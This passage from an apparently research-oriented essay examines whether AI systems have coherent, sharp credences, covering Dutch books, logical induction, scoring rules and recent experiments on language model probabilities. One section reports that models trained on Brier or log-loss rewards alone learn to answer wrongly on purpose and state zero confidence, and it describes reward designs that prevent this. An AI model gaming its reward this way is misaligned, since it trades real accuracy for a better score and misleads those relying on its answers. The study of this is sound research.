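Local protection against exploitation may therefore be enough. A system could quote separate buying and selling prices to strangers, remember what it has turned down, and check its commitments for sure losses before making a large trade. These policies protect it on the bets it actually faces without giving it an exact credence in every proposition. They are less reliable when the system doesn't know what trades it will be offered. In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley says he has become less confident that advanced AI systems will know their future trades, and that this may allow some money pumps against intransitive preferences to work. But an agent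 with complete preferences can also lose out if it forecasts wrongly. For example, it may turn down $10 because it expects an offer of $11, then be offered only $9 or $8.

### Limits of computation

Even constant attempts to exploit an agent could not make it perfectly coherent. The probability axioms require certainty in every logical truth, so a coherent agent that is certain of some mathematical axioms must also be certain of everything that follows from them. In a sufficiently rich language, no computer program can give probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, however long it runs on each sentence.

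Yudkowsky describes how a capable but limited agent might assign inconsistent probabilities. Suppose B is a lemma that helps to prove a theorem A. Asked about A alone, the agent may give a lower probability than it later gives to A and B together, because mentioning B reveals a way to prove A. He expects some limited version of Bayesian rationality to replace the ideal, but acknowledges a large gap in knowledge about what that version would be. In the discussion of Thornley's essay, the researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that all real agents use resources to compute and so have incomplete preferences. He said an agent with truly complete preferences would resemble an "utterly scary god, much bigger than the universe they live in".

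Bales considers the objection that maximizing expected utility is computationally intractable, and that merely behaving as if one did so must therefore be intractable too. He thinks this conclusion is hasty. A system can divide the world into fewer, coarser possibilities, or use a method that only approximates the right answer. Both approaches have drawbacks, but neither is impossible.

Bets on mathematics raise a further difficulty, because some may never pay out. Suppose one ticket pays $1 when someone proves a conjecture and another pays $1 when someone disproves it. An agent that buys them for 70 and 60 cents is sure to lose money, as with the rain tickets. But if it sells them for 40 and 30 cents, it collects 70 cents and might never owe anything, since the conjecture may never be settled. The Dutch book argument then shows only that the two prices should not sum to more than $1. Lower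 probabilities for a claim and its negation likewise sum to no more than 1.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a standard for reasoners with limited computing power. The reasoner sets daily prices for tickets on mathematical claims, and traders buy and sell at those prices while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. It simulates a growing collection of traders with limited budgets and each day finds prices at which their combined trades would earn almost nothing.

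The standard allows a finite number of mistakes. Suppose the inductor prices a claim at 0.7 and its negation at 0.6. A trader can sell it both tickets and make 30 cents. If this happens ten times, the trader makes $3 and the inductor still meets the standard. But the inductor must eventually stop making such errors if a fast trader could keep finding them, because the trader's profits would otherwise grow without limit. Its prices therefore become coherent in the limit, but they need not be coherent on any particular day, and nobody can generally say how long the errors will last.

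A logical inductor nonetheless has an exact price for every claim on every day, because Garrabrant and colleagues designed it so that traders buy and sell at the same price. At any finite time, it can thus be sharp without being coherent, the reverse of an agent with a credal set. A commenter named xuan took the theory to show that the pressure to reason well depends on there being others who would profit from one's mistakes. The algorithm doesn't need outside traders because it simulates its own, but an AI system would need some reason to run anything like it.

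### Acting as if and having a number inside

The forecast is about behaviour. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator named Robert who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. Robert takes every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options fall in between. His choices are equally consistent with a value of $510,000 or $590,000 per life, and he may never have thought of a figure at all.

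The same is true of probabilities. If an agent buys the ticket on H at 40 cents and refuses it at 50, its choices fit every credence between 0.4 and 0.5. The complete class theorem guarantees that at least one probability distribution will fit an undominated policy, but several often will, and the agent's behaviour gives no reason to attribute one of them to it over another. An observer summarizing the evidence about the agent's beliefs would therefore have to use a set of distributions.

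The claim that an agent acts as if it had sharp credences is also empty without some restriction, for example that credences change only in response to evidence. Bales points out that any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some choice of probabilities and utilities. An agent that pays to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might like different foods at different times. Shah has used the same point to argue that coherence alone implies little about an AI system's goals. The point also applies to beliefs, so if an agent buys the ticket at 51 cents and refuses it at 50 cents five minutes later, an observer can say that its credence was sharp and fell.

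Bales sets aside what goes on inside an AI system because he wants to predict its behaviour, but the inside matters for a question about beliefs. One agent might store a credence of 0.45 in H, while another stores the interval [0.1, 0.8] but has settled on a single function from its credal set for making decisions, and that function gives H 0.45. If both agents update the same function on the same evidence, they will accept and refuse exactly the same bets. No bookie could take money from only one of them, so pressure to avoid exploitation can't favour the first agent. A designer short of memory might prefer the first agent, because storing one function takes less memory than storing a whole set.

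## What training on prediction scores rewards

Every large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the model goes through a huge collection of text and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is the logarithmic score, or log loss, of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty.

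Log loss is strictly proper, so training on it pushes these systems towards accuracy as philosophers measure it. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains why developers rarely use the Brier score instead. The Brier score depends on the probability of every possible text, and there are far too many to add up. Log loss is the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability of the text that actually occurred. Shao and colleagues avoided the problem by applying the Brier score to one token at a time. The switch improved the text their models generated, including models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

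### The pull towards frequencies

Suppose a question appears many times in the training text, and the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of x and "no" the rest, its average penalty is

−0.7 ln x − 0.3 ln(1 − x).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/x + 0.3/(1 − x), which is zero only when x = 0.7. The average penalty there is 0.611, compared with 0.693 at x = 0.5 and 0.765 at x = 0.9. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 1 would receive an infinite penalty the first time "no" occurred.

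The prediction that scores best matches a frequency in the text. If 70% of writers repeat a myth, the model minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.7, so an accurate prediction of text can be inaccurate about the world.

On ordinary factual questions they often go together. For *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped answers with the same meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, whatever their size. They propose that a miscalibrated model could still reduce its loss through an easy adjustment. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could reduce its loss by making its most probable answers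 to those questions a little less probable. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect calibration of this kind is equivalent to having no such improvement left. They assume, plausibly, that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn.

This one is easy to learn only if the network can predict its answer before it starts writing. Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned at length about mathematics. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the next, so the models were underconfident. A low loss does not guarantee calibration either. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that a complex model can achieve a low loss mainly by being good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

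### One distribution for each context

The last step of a standard language model, softmax, turns a list of raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Even an untrained network with random weights therefore gives exact, coherent probabilities for the next token, and training changes only their values. Training never compares a credal set with a single distribution, so the sharpness of the output is a result of the design and is not evidence about whether sharp beliefs are more accurate. Log loss could not make that comparison anyway, since it is not defined for sets. A truthful score for imprecise forecasts needs something extra, such as the randomization that Singh and colleagues use.

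The probability of a word is also different from a credence in a proposition. In an example from *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The first probability is tiny because many other words could follow, not because of any doubt that computers are not airplanes. To get something like a credence, Richardson and colleagues rescale the probabilities by roughly the number of plausible continuations, which gives 0.58 and 0.001. These values depend on the choice of method, which the model's training did not determine.

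Log loss also scores each prediction separately. When a text warns against drinking alcohol before driving, log loss rewards the model for predicting "alcohol" after "it is not safe to drink". It doesn't compare that prediction with what the model would predict after "it is safe to drink". The two predictions may still be consistent, because the same weights produce both and much of the text is consistent. But training encourages this consistency only indirectly, and Richardson and colleagues found that pretrained models did poorly on tests of such relations between predictions.

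Better prediction would not necessarily remove the inconsistency. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves this in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* for a collection of text by two authors, one of whom asserts a claim that the other denies. Suppose the author who asserts it wrote 70% of the formal passages and 30% of the informal ones. The best possible predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one, and training on more text of the same kind would only bring a model closer to those two numbers. If users treat the numbers as the model's betting prices, a bookie can ask formally and sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents, then ask informally and buy the same ticket back for 30 cents. The bookie keeps 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

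One could object that the model has made no mistake, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees that it is, but replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim itself. The model is coherent as a forecaster of text but not as an adviser on whether the claim is true. Its two answers don't amount to the interval [0.3, 0.7], because an agent with that interval would buy at 30 cents and sell at 70, whereas this model buys at 70 and sells at 30.

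### Rewards for correct answers

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. When a program can check the answers, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

This reward is not a strictly proper score for the model's probabilities. Suppose the model cannot tell some questions apart, and "yes" is correct for 70% of them. If it answers "yes" with probability x, its expected reward is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x, which is highest when x = 1. Under log loss, the best value of x would be 0.7. The reward is in effect one minus the absolute score, which also favours certainty. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training on rewards can lead a model to put much of its probability on single outputs. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models with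 this kind of later training were often overconfident.

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, but a reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on that stated confidence. A correct answer scores 1 whether the model claims to be 5% or 95% sure. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward:

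reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The balance between the two terms matters because a model can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. The table compares this strategy with an honest attempt at a hard question, where the best answer has a 40% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of 40%.

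| Reward | Honest attempt | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.08 | 0 |
| Correctness minus log loss | −0.27 | 0 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models learn the trick. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Brier score or log loss alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero. On a set of reading questions with some of the sources removed, doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy from 21% to about 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. With a single Brier penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of a model rewarded only for correctness. Another way to avoid the trick is to reward only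 the confidence the model states in an answer it has already given, as *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) does.

Damani and colleagues used the single penalty to improve calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 reading questions and measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. After training on correctness alone, the gap was 0.37 and accuracy was 63.0%. With the Brier term, the gap was 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 before reinforcement learning, 0.46 after training on correctness and 0.21 with the Brier term. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence hardly helped, so the improvement came mainly from the reward.

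Later work varies the design. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) applies a reward to the model's own probabilities instead of a stated number. The model picks an option at random according to those probabilities, and the reward is 1 if the option is correct or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. On average, this adjusts the weights in the same direction as the Brier score would. Tan and colleagues also tried strictly proper rewards that punish overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. In theory, these rewards all favour the same stated confidence, but the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalised less.

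These rewards do favor one particular number, the share of correct answers among the cases that the network treats alike, because stating it gives the best expected score. That share can be exact even if there is little evidence about each case. For example, a model trained on thousands of strangers' bags could learn how often the next object is toothpaste, whereas Elga's onlooker has seen only one bag and so has no such record. A model facing an unfamiliar kind of question is in a similar position to the onlooker, but it will still state an exact number because its instructions ask for one.

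The rewards also don't compare a model's answers with one another. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences in rival answers should sum to no more than 1. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the sums stayed close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but went above 1 on other kinds, though they were still closer to 1 than after training on correctness alone.

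### Training against a bookie

Dragonevskiy adds the missing comparison by making a simulated trader part of training. The model minimizes

task loss + λ × (trader's guaranteed profit) + μ × (Brier penalty),

where λ and μ set the weights of the added terms. The task is to answer factual questions, and the Brier penalty applies to claims whose truth is known. The model's credence in a claim is the probability that it gives to an affirmative answer.

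The trader uses two kinds of Dutch book. One combines bets on a claim and its negation, and guarantees a profit of |p(X) + p(not X) − 1|/2 per dollar staked, which is 0.15 for credences of 0.7 and 0.6. The other applies when credence in the same claim differs between question formats, and its profit is half the difference. Larger books could expose subtler incoherence, but checking a large set of credences for full coherence is computationally intractable, so any practical trader must be limited in a similar way.

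In a first experiment without the Brier penalty, half of the four training runs ended badly. A model can make itself unexploitable by giving every claim 0.5, or by adopting extreme credences that agree with each other but have little to do with the truth, and Dragonevskiy found both patterns. With the penalty added, the trader's profits in a 1.5-billion-parameter model were as follows, averaged over ten runs for each kind of training:

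| Training | Profit from negations | Profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Task only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Task and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Task, Brier penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The full objective did not reduce accuracy. The model answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly after training on it, compared with 83.2% after training on the task alone. The model also became more coherent about chains of comparisons, such as A being taller than B and B taller than C, although the trader had never bet on them. The gains also appeared in a model from another developer. At 7 billion parameters, however, one of four runs collapsed, and Dragonevskiy had to change the weights on the added terms to prevent this.

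The third row is the most useful for the forecast because it isolates the effect of applying a strictly proper score to each claim separately. The Brier penalty alone cut the profit from negations by a factor of about 2.4, which makes sense, since it pulled the credence in a true claim towards 1 and the credence in its negation towards 0. It did not reduce the profit across formats. A perfectly accurate model would have neither kind of incoherence, but training stopped well short of perfect accuracy, and the trader accounted for most of the improvement.

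Dragonevskiy also tried correcting the untrained model's credences afterwards by moving them to nearby coherent ones. This raised accuracy on pairs of claims and negations from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered it across formats from 50.0% to 46.8%. The drop is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a better Brier score, whereas accuracy here only measures how often the model gives the right answer the higher credence. Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.55 in one format and 0.10 in another. Replacing both with their average, 0.325, lowers the total Brier penalty from about 1.01 to 0.91, but the true claim is now below 0.5 in both formats, so both answers count as wrong.

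The paper also gives a reason to doubt that models become coherent just by getting larger. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit was 0.024 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and almost zero for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models from the same family. But part of this apparent gain was overconfidence, because the larger models gave nearly every claim a credence close to 0 or 1. A model that gives a false claim a credence of 1 and its negation a credence of 0 is coherent but wrong about both. A 3-billion-parameter model from a different developer did not show this pattern, so the pattern may depend on how developers train a model after pretraining and not on size alone.

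In all these experiments the trader buys and sells at one price, as de Finetti's bookie did. Dragonevskiy proposes letting the model quote separate buying and selling prices, and conjectures that the gap between them would come to reflect the model's real uncertainty. The experiments do not test this conjecture.

### Models that keep a set of distributions

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) build language models with lower and upper probabilities. They start with one pretrained model and train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change its behaviour. The adapters learn from the same dataset but differ in settings such as the learning rate and in which examples they see. Each gives its own distribution over answers, and the credal set contains those five distributions and every weighted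 average of them.

Developers normally average such a group into one distribution. That loses information, because five adapters that each give a different answer the highest probability can have the same average as five that each give all the answers similar probabilities. Manchingal and colleagues instead keep the lowest and highest probability the group gives each answer. The system returns a single answer only if its lowest probability is above the highest probability of every rival. Otherwise it returns every answer this test has not ruled out.

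The rule is more cautious than maximality. Suppose one adapter gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.35 and 0.3. Both adapters give the first answer a higher probability, so maximality would return only that one. But the second answer's upper probability of 0.4 is above the first's lower probability of 0.35, so the system returns both.

Manchingal and colleagues tested the system on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, it committed to an answer 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. Its caution was most useful when the evidence was bad. In a test with questions about a passage, the system committed to an answer on 31–48% of questions when given the right passage and 4–8% when given a wrong one, without anyone having to choose a confidence threshold.

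The comparison with averaging is closer. When each method answered only the 80% of passage questions it was surest about, one of the models was 79.5% accurate by itself, 84.5% with the five adapters averaged and 85.0% with the credal set. Nearly all of that gain came from using five adapters rather than from keeping their predictions separate. Averaging did slightly better on some other tests, while the credal set's largest advantage over averaging was about 8 percentage points.

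Running five adapters takes about five times as much compute as running one model. The intervals also tend to be too narrow, because five adapters are a small sample of the ways training could have gone, and all five can agree on an error inherited from the shared pretrained model. The system was also cautious on open-ended questions, often returning several answers where a user might have wanted one.

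These systems show that a useful language model doesn't have to summarize its uncertainty in a single distribution. They are weaker evidence about what training favours. Log loss trained each adapter to give one distribution, and the system has a set of distributions because its designers kept all five adapters. Also, the width of an interval measures how much the adapters disagree, which may have little to do with how much the evidence leaves open. If all five learned to give heads on the mystery coin a probability of 0.5, the system would have a sharp credence in the case where defenders of imprecision most want an interval.

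The cost of running several models might still lead developers to prefer sharp systems. But that is a reason to use one model instead of five, and an ensemble that averages five models into a single sharp prediction costs just as much to run. A developer who has already paid for five adapters can keep all five predictions on a multiple-choice question at almost no extra cost.

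## What experiments show about the probabilities of language models

Experiments can test whether a language model's probabilities are coherent and whether they are sharp. To test coherence, researchers can ask a model about logically related propositions and check whether its answers are consistent. Testing sharpness is harder because they have to find out whether a single number is enough to describe the model's belief in each proposition or whether an interval is needed.

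Most researchers have tested only whether models' probabilities are coherent. They ask for a single number, so neither good nor bad results show whether the belief behind it is sharp. Suppose a model had the interval [0.4, 0.7] for rain and [0.3, 0.6] for no rain, and answered each question with an arbitrary number from the interval. It might give rain 0.7 in one conversation and no rain 0.6 in another. These add up to more than 1, so the model would look incoherent, even though every probability function in its credal set obeys the axioms. If it always answered from the same function, it would look both coherent and sharp.

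### Dutch books against stock forecasts

De Finetti's theorem lets researchers measure incoherence without knowing which forecasts came true. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" means at least about one standard deviation. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation.

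A computer then searches for the Dutch book with the highest guaranteed profit, meaning the profit in the bookie's worst outcome. It treats the model's probabilities as prices at which the bookie can buy or sell. The sizes of the bets can add up to no more than one ticket, because otherwise the bookie could double a guaranteed profit by doubling every bet. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

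In one especially incoherent forecast, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise", although the first two add up to only 0.7833. The bookie therefore buys a third of a ticket on each separate event and sells a third of a ticket on the combination, paying 26.11 cents and collecting 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bookie keeps 1.11 cents.

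The profit also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. Raising each of the two separate probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the combined one by 0.0111 would make the three coherent. Andrews and Sarkar show that the largest guaranteed profit always equals the smallest d for which changing each probability by at most d can make the set coherent.

Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that had seemed particularly coherent in early trials. Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average guaranteed profit was 0.0021 per dollar staked, and in six cases it was at least 0.01. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. The experiments also covered 14 other models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the 15 models, the average profit was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B and highest for Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199.

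Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Small amounts of incoherence reduce accuracy very little. If each of the 14 probabilities is within 0.002 of a coherent set, the accuracy gain that the dominance theorem guarantees is less than 0.0001 in the total Brier penalty. Training that rewards only accuracy would therefore do little to remove such small incoherence.

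How the questions were asked made a large difference. Profits rose when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks or several days, and even irrelevant remarks could raise them. Telling GPT-OSS-120B that the user's phone battery was at 70% made it less coherent, and a user's uninformed guess of 70% was among the remarks that reduced coherence most. A plausible explanation is that the model moved its answers to many different questions towards 70%, but an event and its complement can't both have a probability of 70%.

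When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions together, its incoherence almost disappeared. It could evidently produce coherent probabilities, but it did not use the same set in every conversation. Its answers were identical in all five runs 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence. This is also evidence against the idea that it was picking numbers at random from an interval. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that models' probabilities often broke the axioms across conversations, while stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation.

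### Statements and their negations

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared an ordinary language model with Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For example, one sentence might imply another, contradict it, or leave it open. They asked each system whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

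Li and colleagues got probabilities from the ordinary model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two ways. In one test, the model wrote them as numbers. In the other, the researchers took the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer.

| System | Average error in the sum | Average sum | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written numbers | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |
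| Qwen3.8-27B, first word | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |

The error is the distance between the pair's sum and 1. Jev's error was the smallest, but it was still about five times what the variation between its repeated answers would produce. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Asking all the questions about an item together made a difference for GPT-OSS-120B but not for Jev.

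The two sets of figures for Qwen3.8-27B err in opposite directions, so some of the incoherence comes from the method of reading off a probability. The other results don't fit an interpretation of sums above 1 as upper probabilities or sums below 1 as lower probabilities. When A and B can't both be true, the lower probability of "A or B" must be at least the sum of their lower probabilities, but the first-word figures fell short of that sum by 0.041 on average. Jev gave "either of the other two labels" 0.050 less on average than "not this label", although the two phrases describe the same event and should have the same upper probability. The simpler explanation is that the systems respond to the form of the question. For instance, Jev overestimated the probability that any single label applied, giving such statements 0.38 on average when only one in three was true.

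Some models do much better on negations. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 political questions that people had answered in an earlier experiment. Its probabilities for an event and its complement summed to almost exactly 1. But it sometimes judged "A and B" more probable than one of its parts, or "A or B" less probable than one of its parts. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.2 and "A and B" a probability of 0.3. A bookie can sell it a ticket on "A and B" for 30 cents and buy a ticket on B from it for 20 cents. Whenever the model's ticket pays, the bookie's does too, so the model loses at least 10 cents. A model can therefore pass the negation test and still be open to other Dutch books.

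### Changing beliefs in response to evidence

Bayes' theorem also determines how credences should change. If a remark is four times as likely from a fan of Jane Austen as from a fan of Shakespeare, hearing it should multiply the odds in favour of Austen by four. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models on cases like this. They measured the probability a model assigned to each author's name before and after the remark, and to the remark after each name. They then calculated the correlation between the actual changes in the log odds and the changes that Bayes' theorem requires.

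The correlation was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion. Across all the models, it closely tracked the logarithm of the number of parameters. But the correlation can be high even when the changes are the wrong size. A model whose changes were always exactly half as large as they should be would have a correlation of 1.

All the models changed their probabilities too little. In the largest Qwen model, the log odds moved about 0.48 times as far as Bayes' theorem required. At that rate, a model that starts with even odds and receives the remark about Austen ends up at about 0.66 instead of 0.80. Imran and colleagues tested only pretrained models of up to about 15 billion parameters, so the size of this shortfall may differ in larger models or those with further training.

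Another test uses the fact that a Bayesian can't expect its credence to move in a particular direction. Suppose a model has seen some coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next one. If it would move to 0.64 after heads and 0.54 after tails, its expected new probability is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.6, the same as its current one. Researchers can check this by having the model generate more tosses and seeing whether its predictions drift on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which language models failed this test on simple artificial data.

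*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) cites *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chacha Chen et al., 2026) for the view that models' beliefs violate the probability axioms when expressed as probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that answered without reasoning first could not reliably calculate even simple updates.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimated probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, instead of asking the models for numbers. They trained probes, small classifiers that use this activity to estimate whether a model treats a statement as true, false or neither. For pairs of statements P and x, they estimated probabilities for P, for x, and for "Given x, P".

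In every model and subject area, at most 0.21% of the pairs met all the conditions for coherence, but the estimates usually came close. Reaching the nearest coherent set required a typical change of 0.015 per probability for statements about where cities are, 0.052 for medical statements and 0.062 for definitions of words. These distances suggest that the models' probabilities are roughly coherent, at least as the probes measure them, even though a yes-or-no test of coherence would fail nearly all the pairs.

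Dies and colleagues also measured each belief's stability. They considered the other statements that the model does not reject, and calculated the share that leave the belief's probability above a threshold when the model takes them as given. Beliefs with the same probability could differ a good deal in stability, and probability accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. When Dies and colleagues challenged pairs of equally probable beliefs in conversation, the less stable beliefs changed more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

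Sharp credences can differ in resilience, as with the fair coin and the mystery coin, so differences in stability don't show that the models' beliefs are imprecise. The single numbers in this experiment don't show that the beliefs are sharp either, because the probes would have produced single numbers however the models represented their uncertainty.

### One number behind many choices

Smolin and Wilder come closer to testing sharpness. They ask whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, can predict its other answers about the same case.

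Smolin and Wilder tested nine models in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each area had 500 cases, and each model gave 16 answers per case. Three answers reported a probability, one as an exact number and two by multiple choice. The other 13 were decisions. One answered a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 came from four decision problems, each presented in three ways. For example, they told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, said that missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. An agent that maximizes expected value would make the same choice in all three versions.

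Their statistical model gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. The probability of a "yes" to decision j then follows

log odds of "yes" = aⱼ + bⱼ × (log odds of z),

where bⱼ is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated aⱼ and bⱼ from some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

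For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time and explained roughly 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable. The exact probability that the best models reported had more than 90% of the predictive power of a z inferred from all the other answers. Smolin and Wilder also gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, but this did not noticeably improve the predictions.

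The probability a model gives for a case can differ between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's weights therefore don't fix one exact probability for each case, although a particular run may settle on one.

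### Why one number could also fit an imprecise agent

One would expect these results if capable models had sharp credences, but an imprecise agent could produce many of them too. Each decision had only two possible answers, so a model could not show that it ranked neither option above the other. Every bet also won points if the event happened and lost 1 point if it did not, so a model never had the chance to bet against the event.

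Suppose an agent has the interval [0.1, 0.8] for an event and follows maximin expected utility, so it judges each bet by its lowest expected gain. For a bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses 1 point otherwise, the lowest expected gain is 0.1r − 0.9. The agent accepts the bet when r is 19, is indifferent when r is 9, and declines when r is 4 or 2. These choices depend only on the lower probability, so a single number predicts them all, and an agent with a sharp credence of 0.1 would make the same ones.

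The agents differ when they are offered the other side of the bet, which wins 1 point if the event does not happen and loses 2 points if it does. The agent with a sharp credence of 0.1 expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points and accepts. The imprecise agent's worst-case expected value is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4 points, so it declines, as it did the bet that wins 2 points if the event happens. An agent that maximizes expected value with a sharp credence would never decline both sides unless both had an expected value of zero.

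Still, a second number did not improve the predictions, which is some evidence against intervals. If a model reported the middle of its interval, bet according to the lower end, and had intervals of very different widths for different cases, its bets would often not match its reports, and a second number should help. Smolin and Wilder also found that models often needed a higher probability before saying yes when the decision was framed as a bet. This fits cautious betting with an interval, though they point out that it could be ordinary risk aversion. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

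So the strongest models probably don't report one number and bet according to another. They could still be imprecise agents that settle on a single probability function when they have to answer. Every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, which gave a model the chance to do this. On Moss's account of imprecise credences, an agent may identify with different functions on different occasions, which would produce variation between runs like that found by Smolin and Wilder. But a sharp agent whose reasoning sometimes led it to different conclusions would show the same variation.

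In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), seven open-weight language models compared pairs of cities by population, atoms by half-life, jokes by quality and outcomes of moral dilemmas. Some of their preferences were circular in ways that no single ranking could explain, even with random errors added. A statistical model with several rankings predicted new answers better than one with a single ranking. The language models may resemble a committee whose members have different opinions, but the data would also fit a language model that used one complete ranking at a time and switched between them. The tasks involved ranking items rather than betting on uncertain events, so the result does not contradict Smolin and Wilder's.

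### Asking for intervals

In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models directly for the lowest and highest probability that each answer was correct. They required the lower probabilities to sum to no more than 1 and repeated the question until the model's response met this condition.

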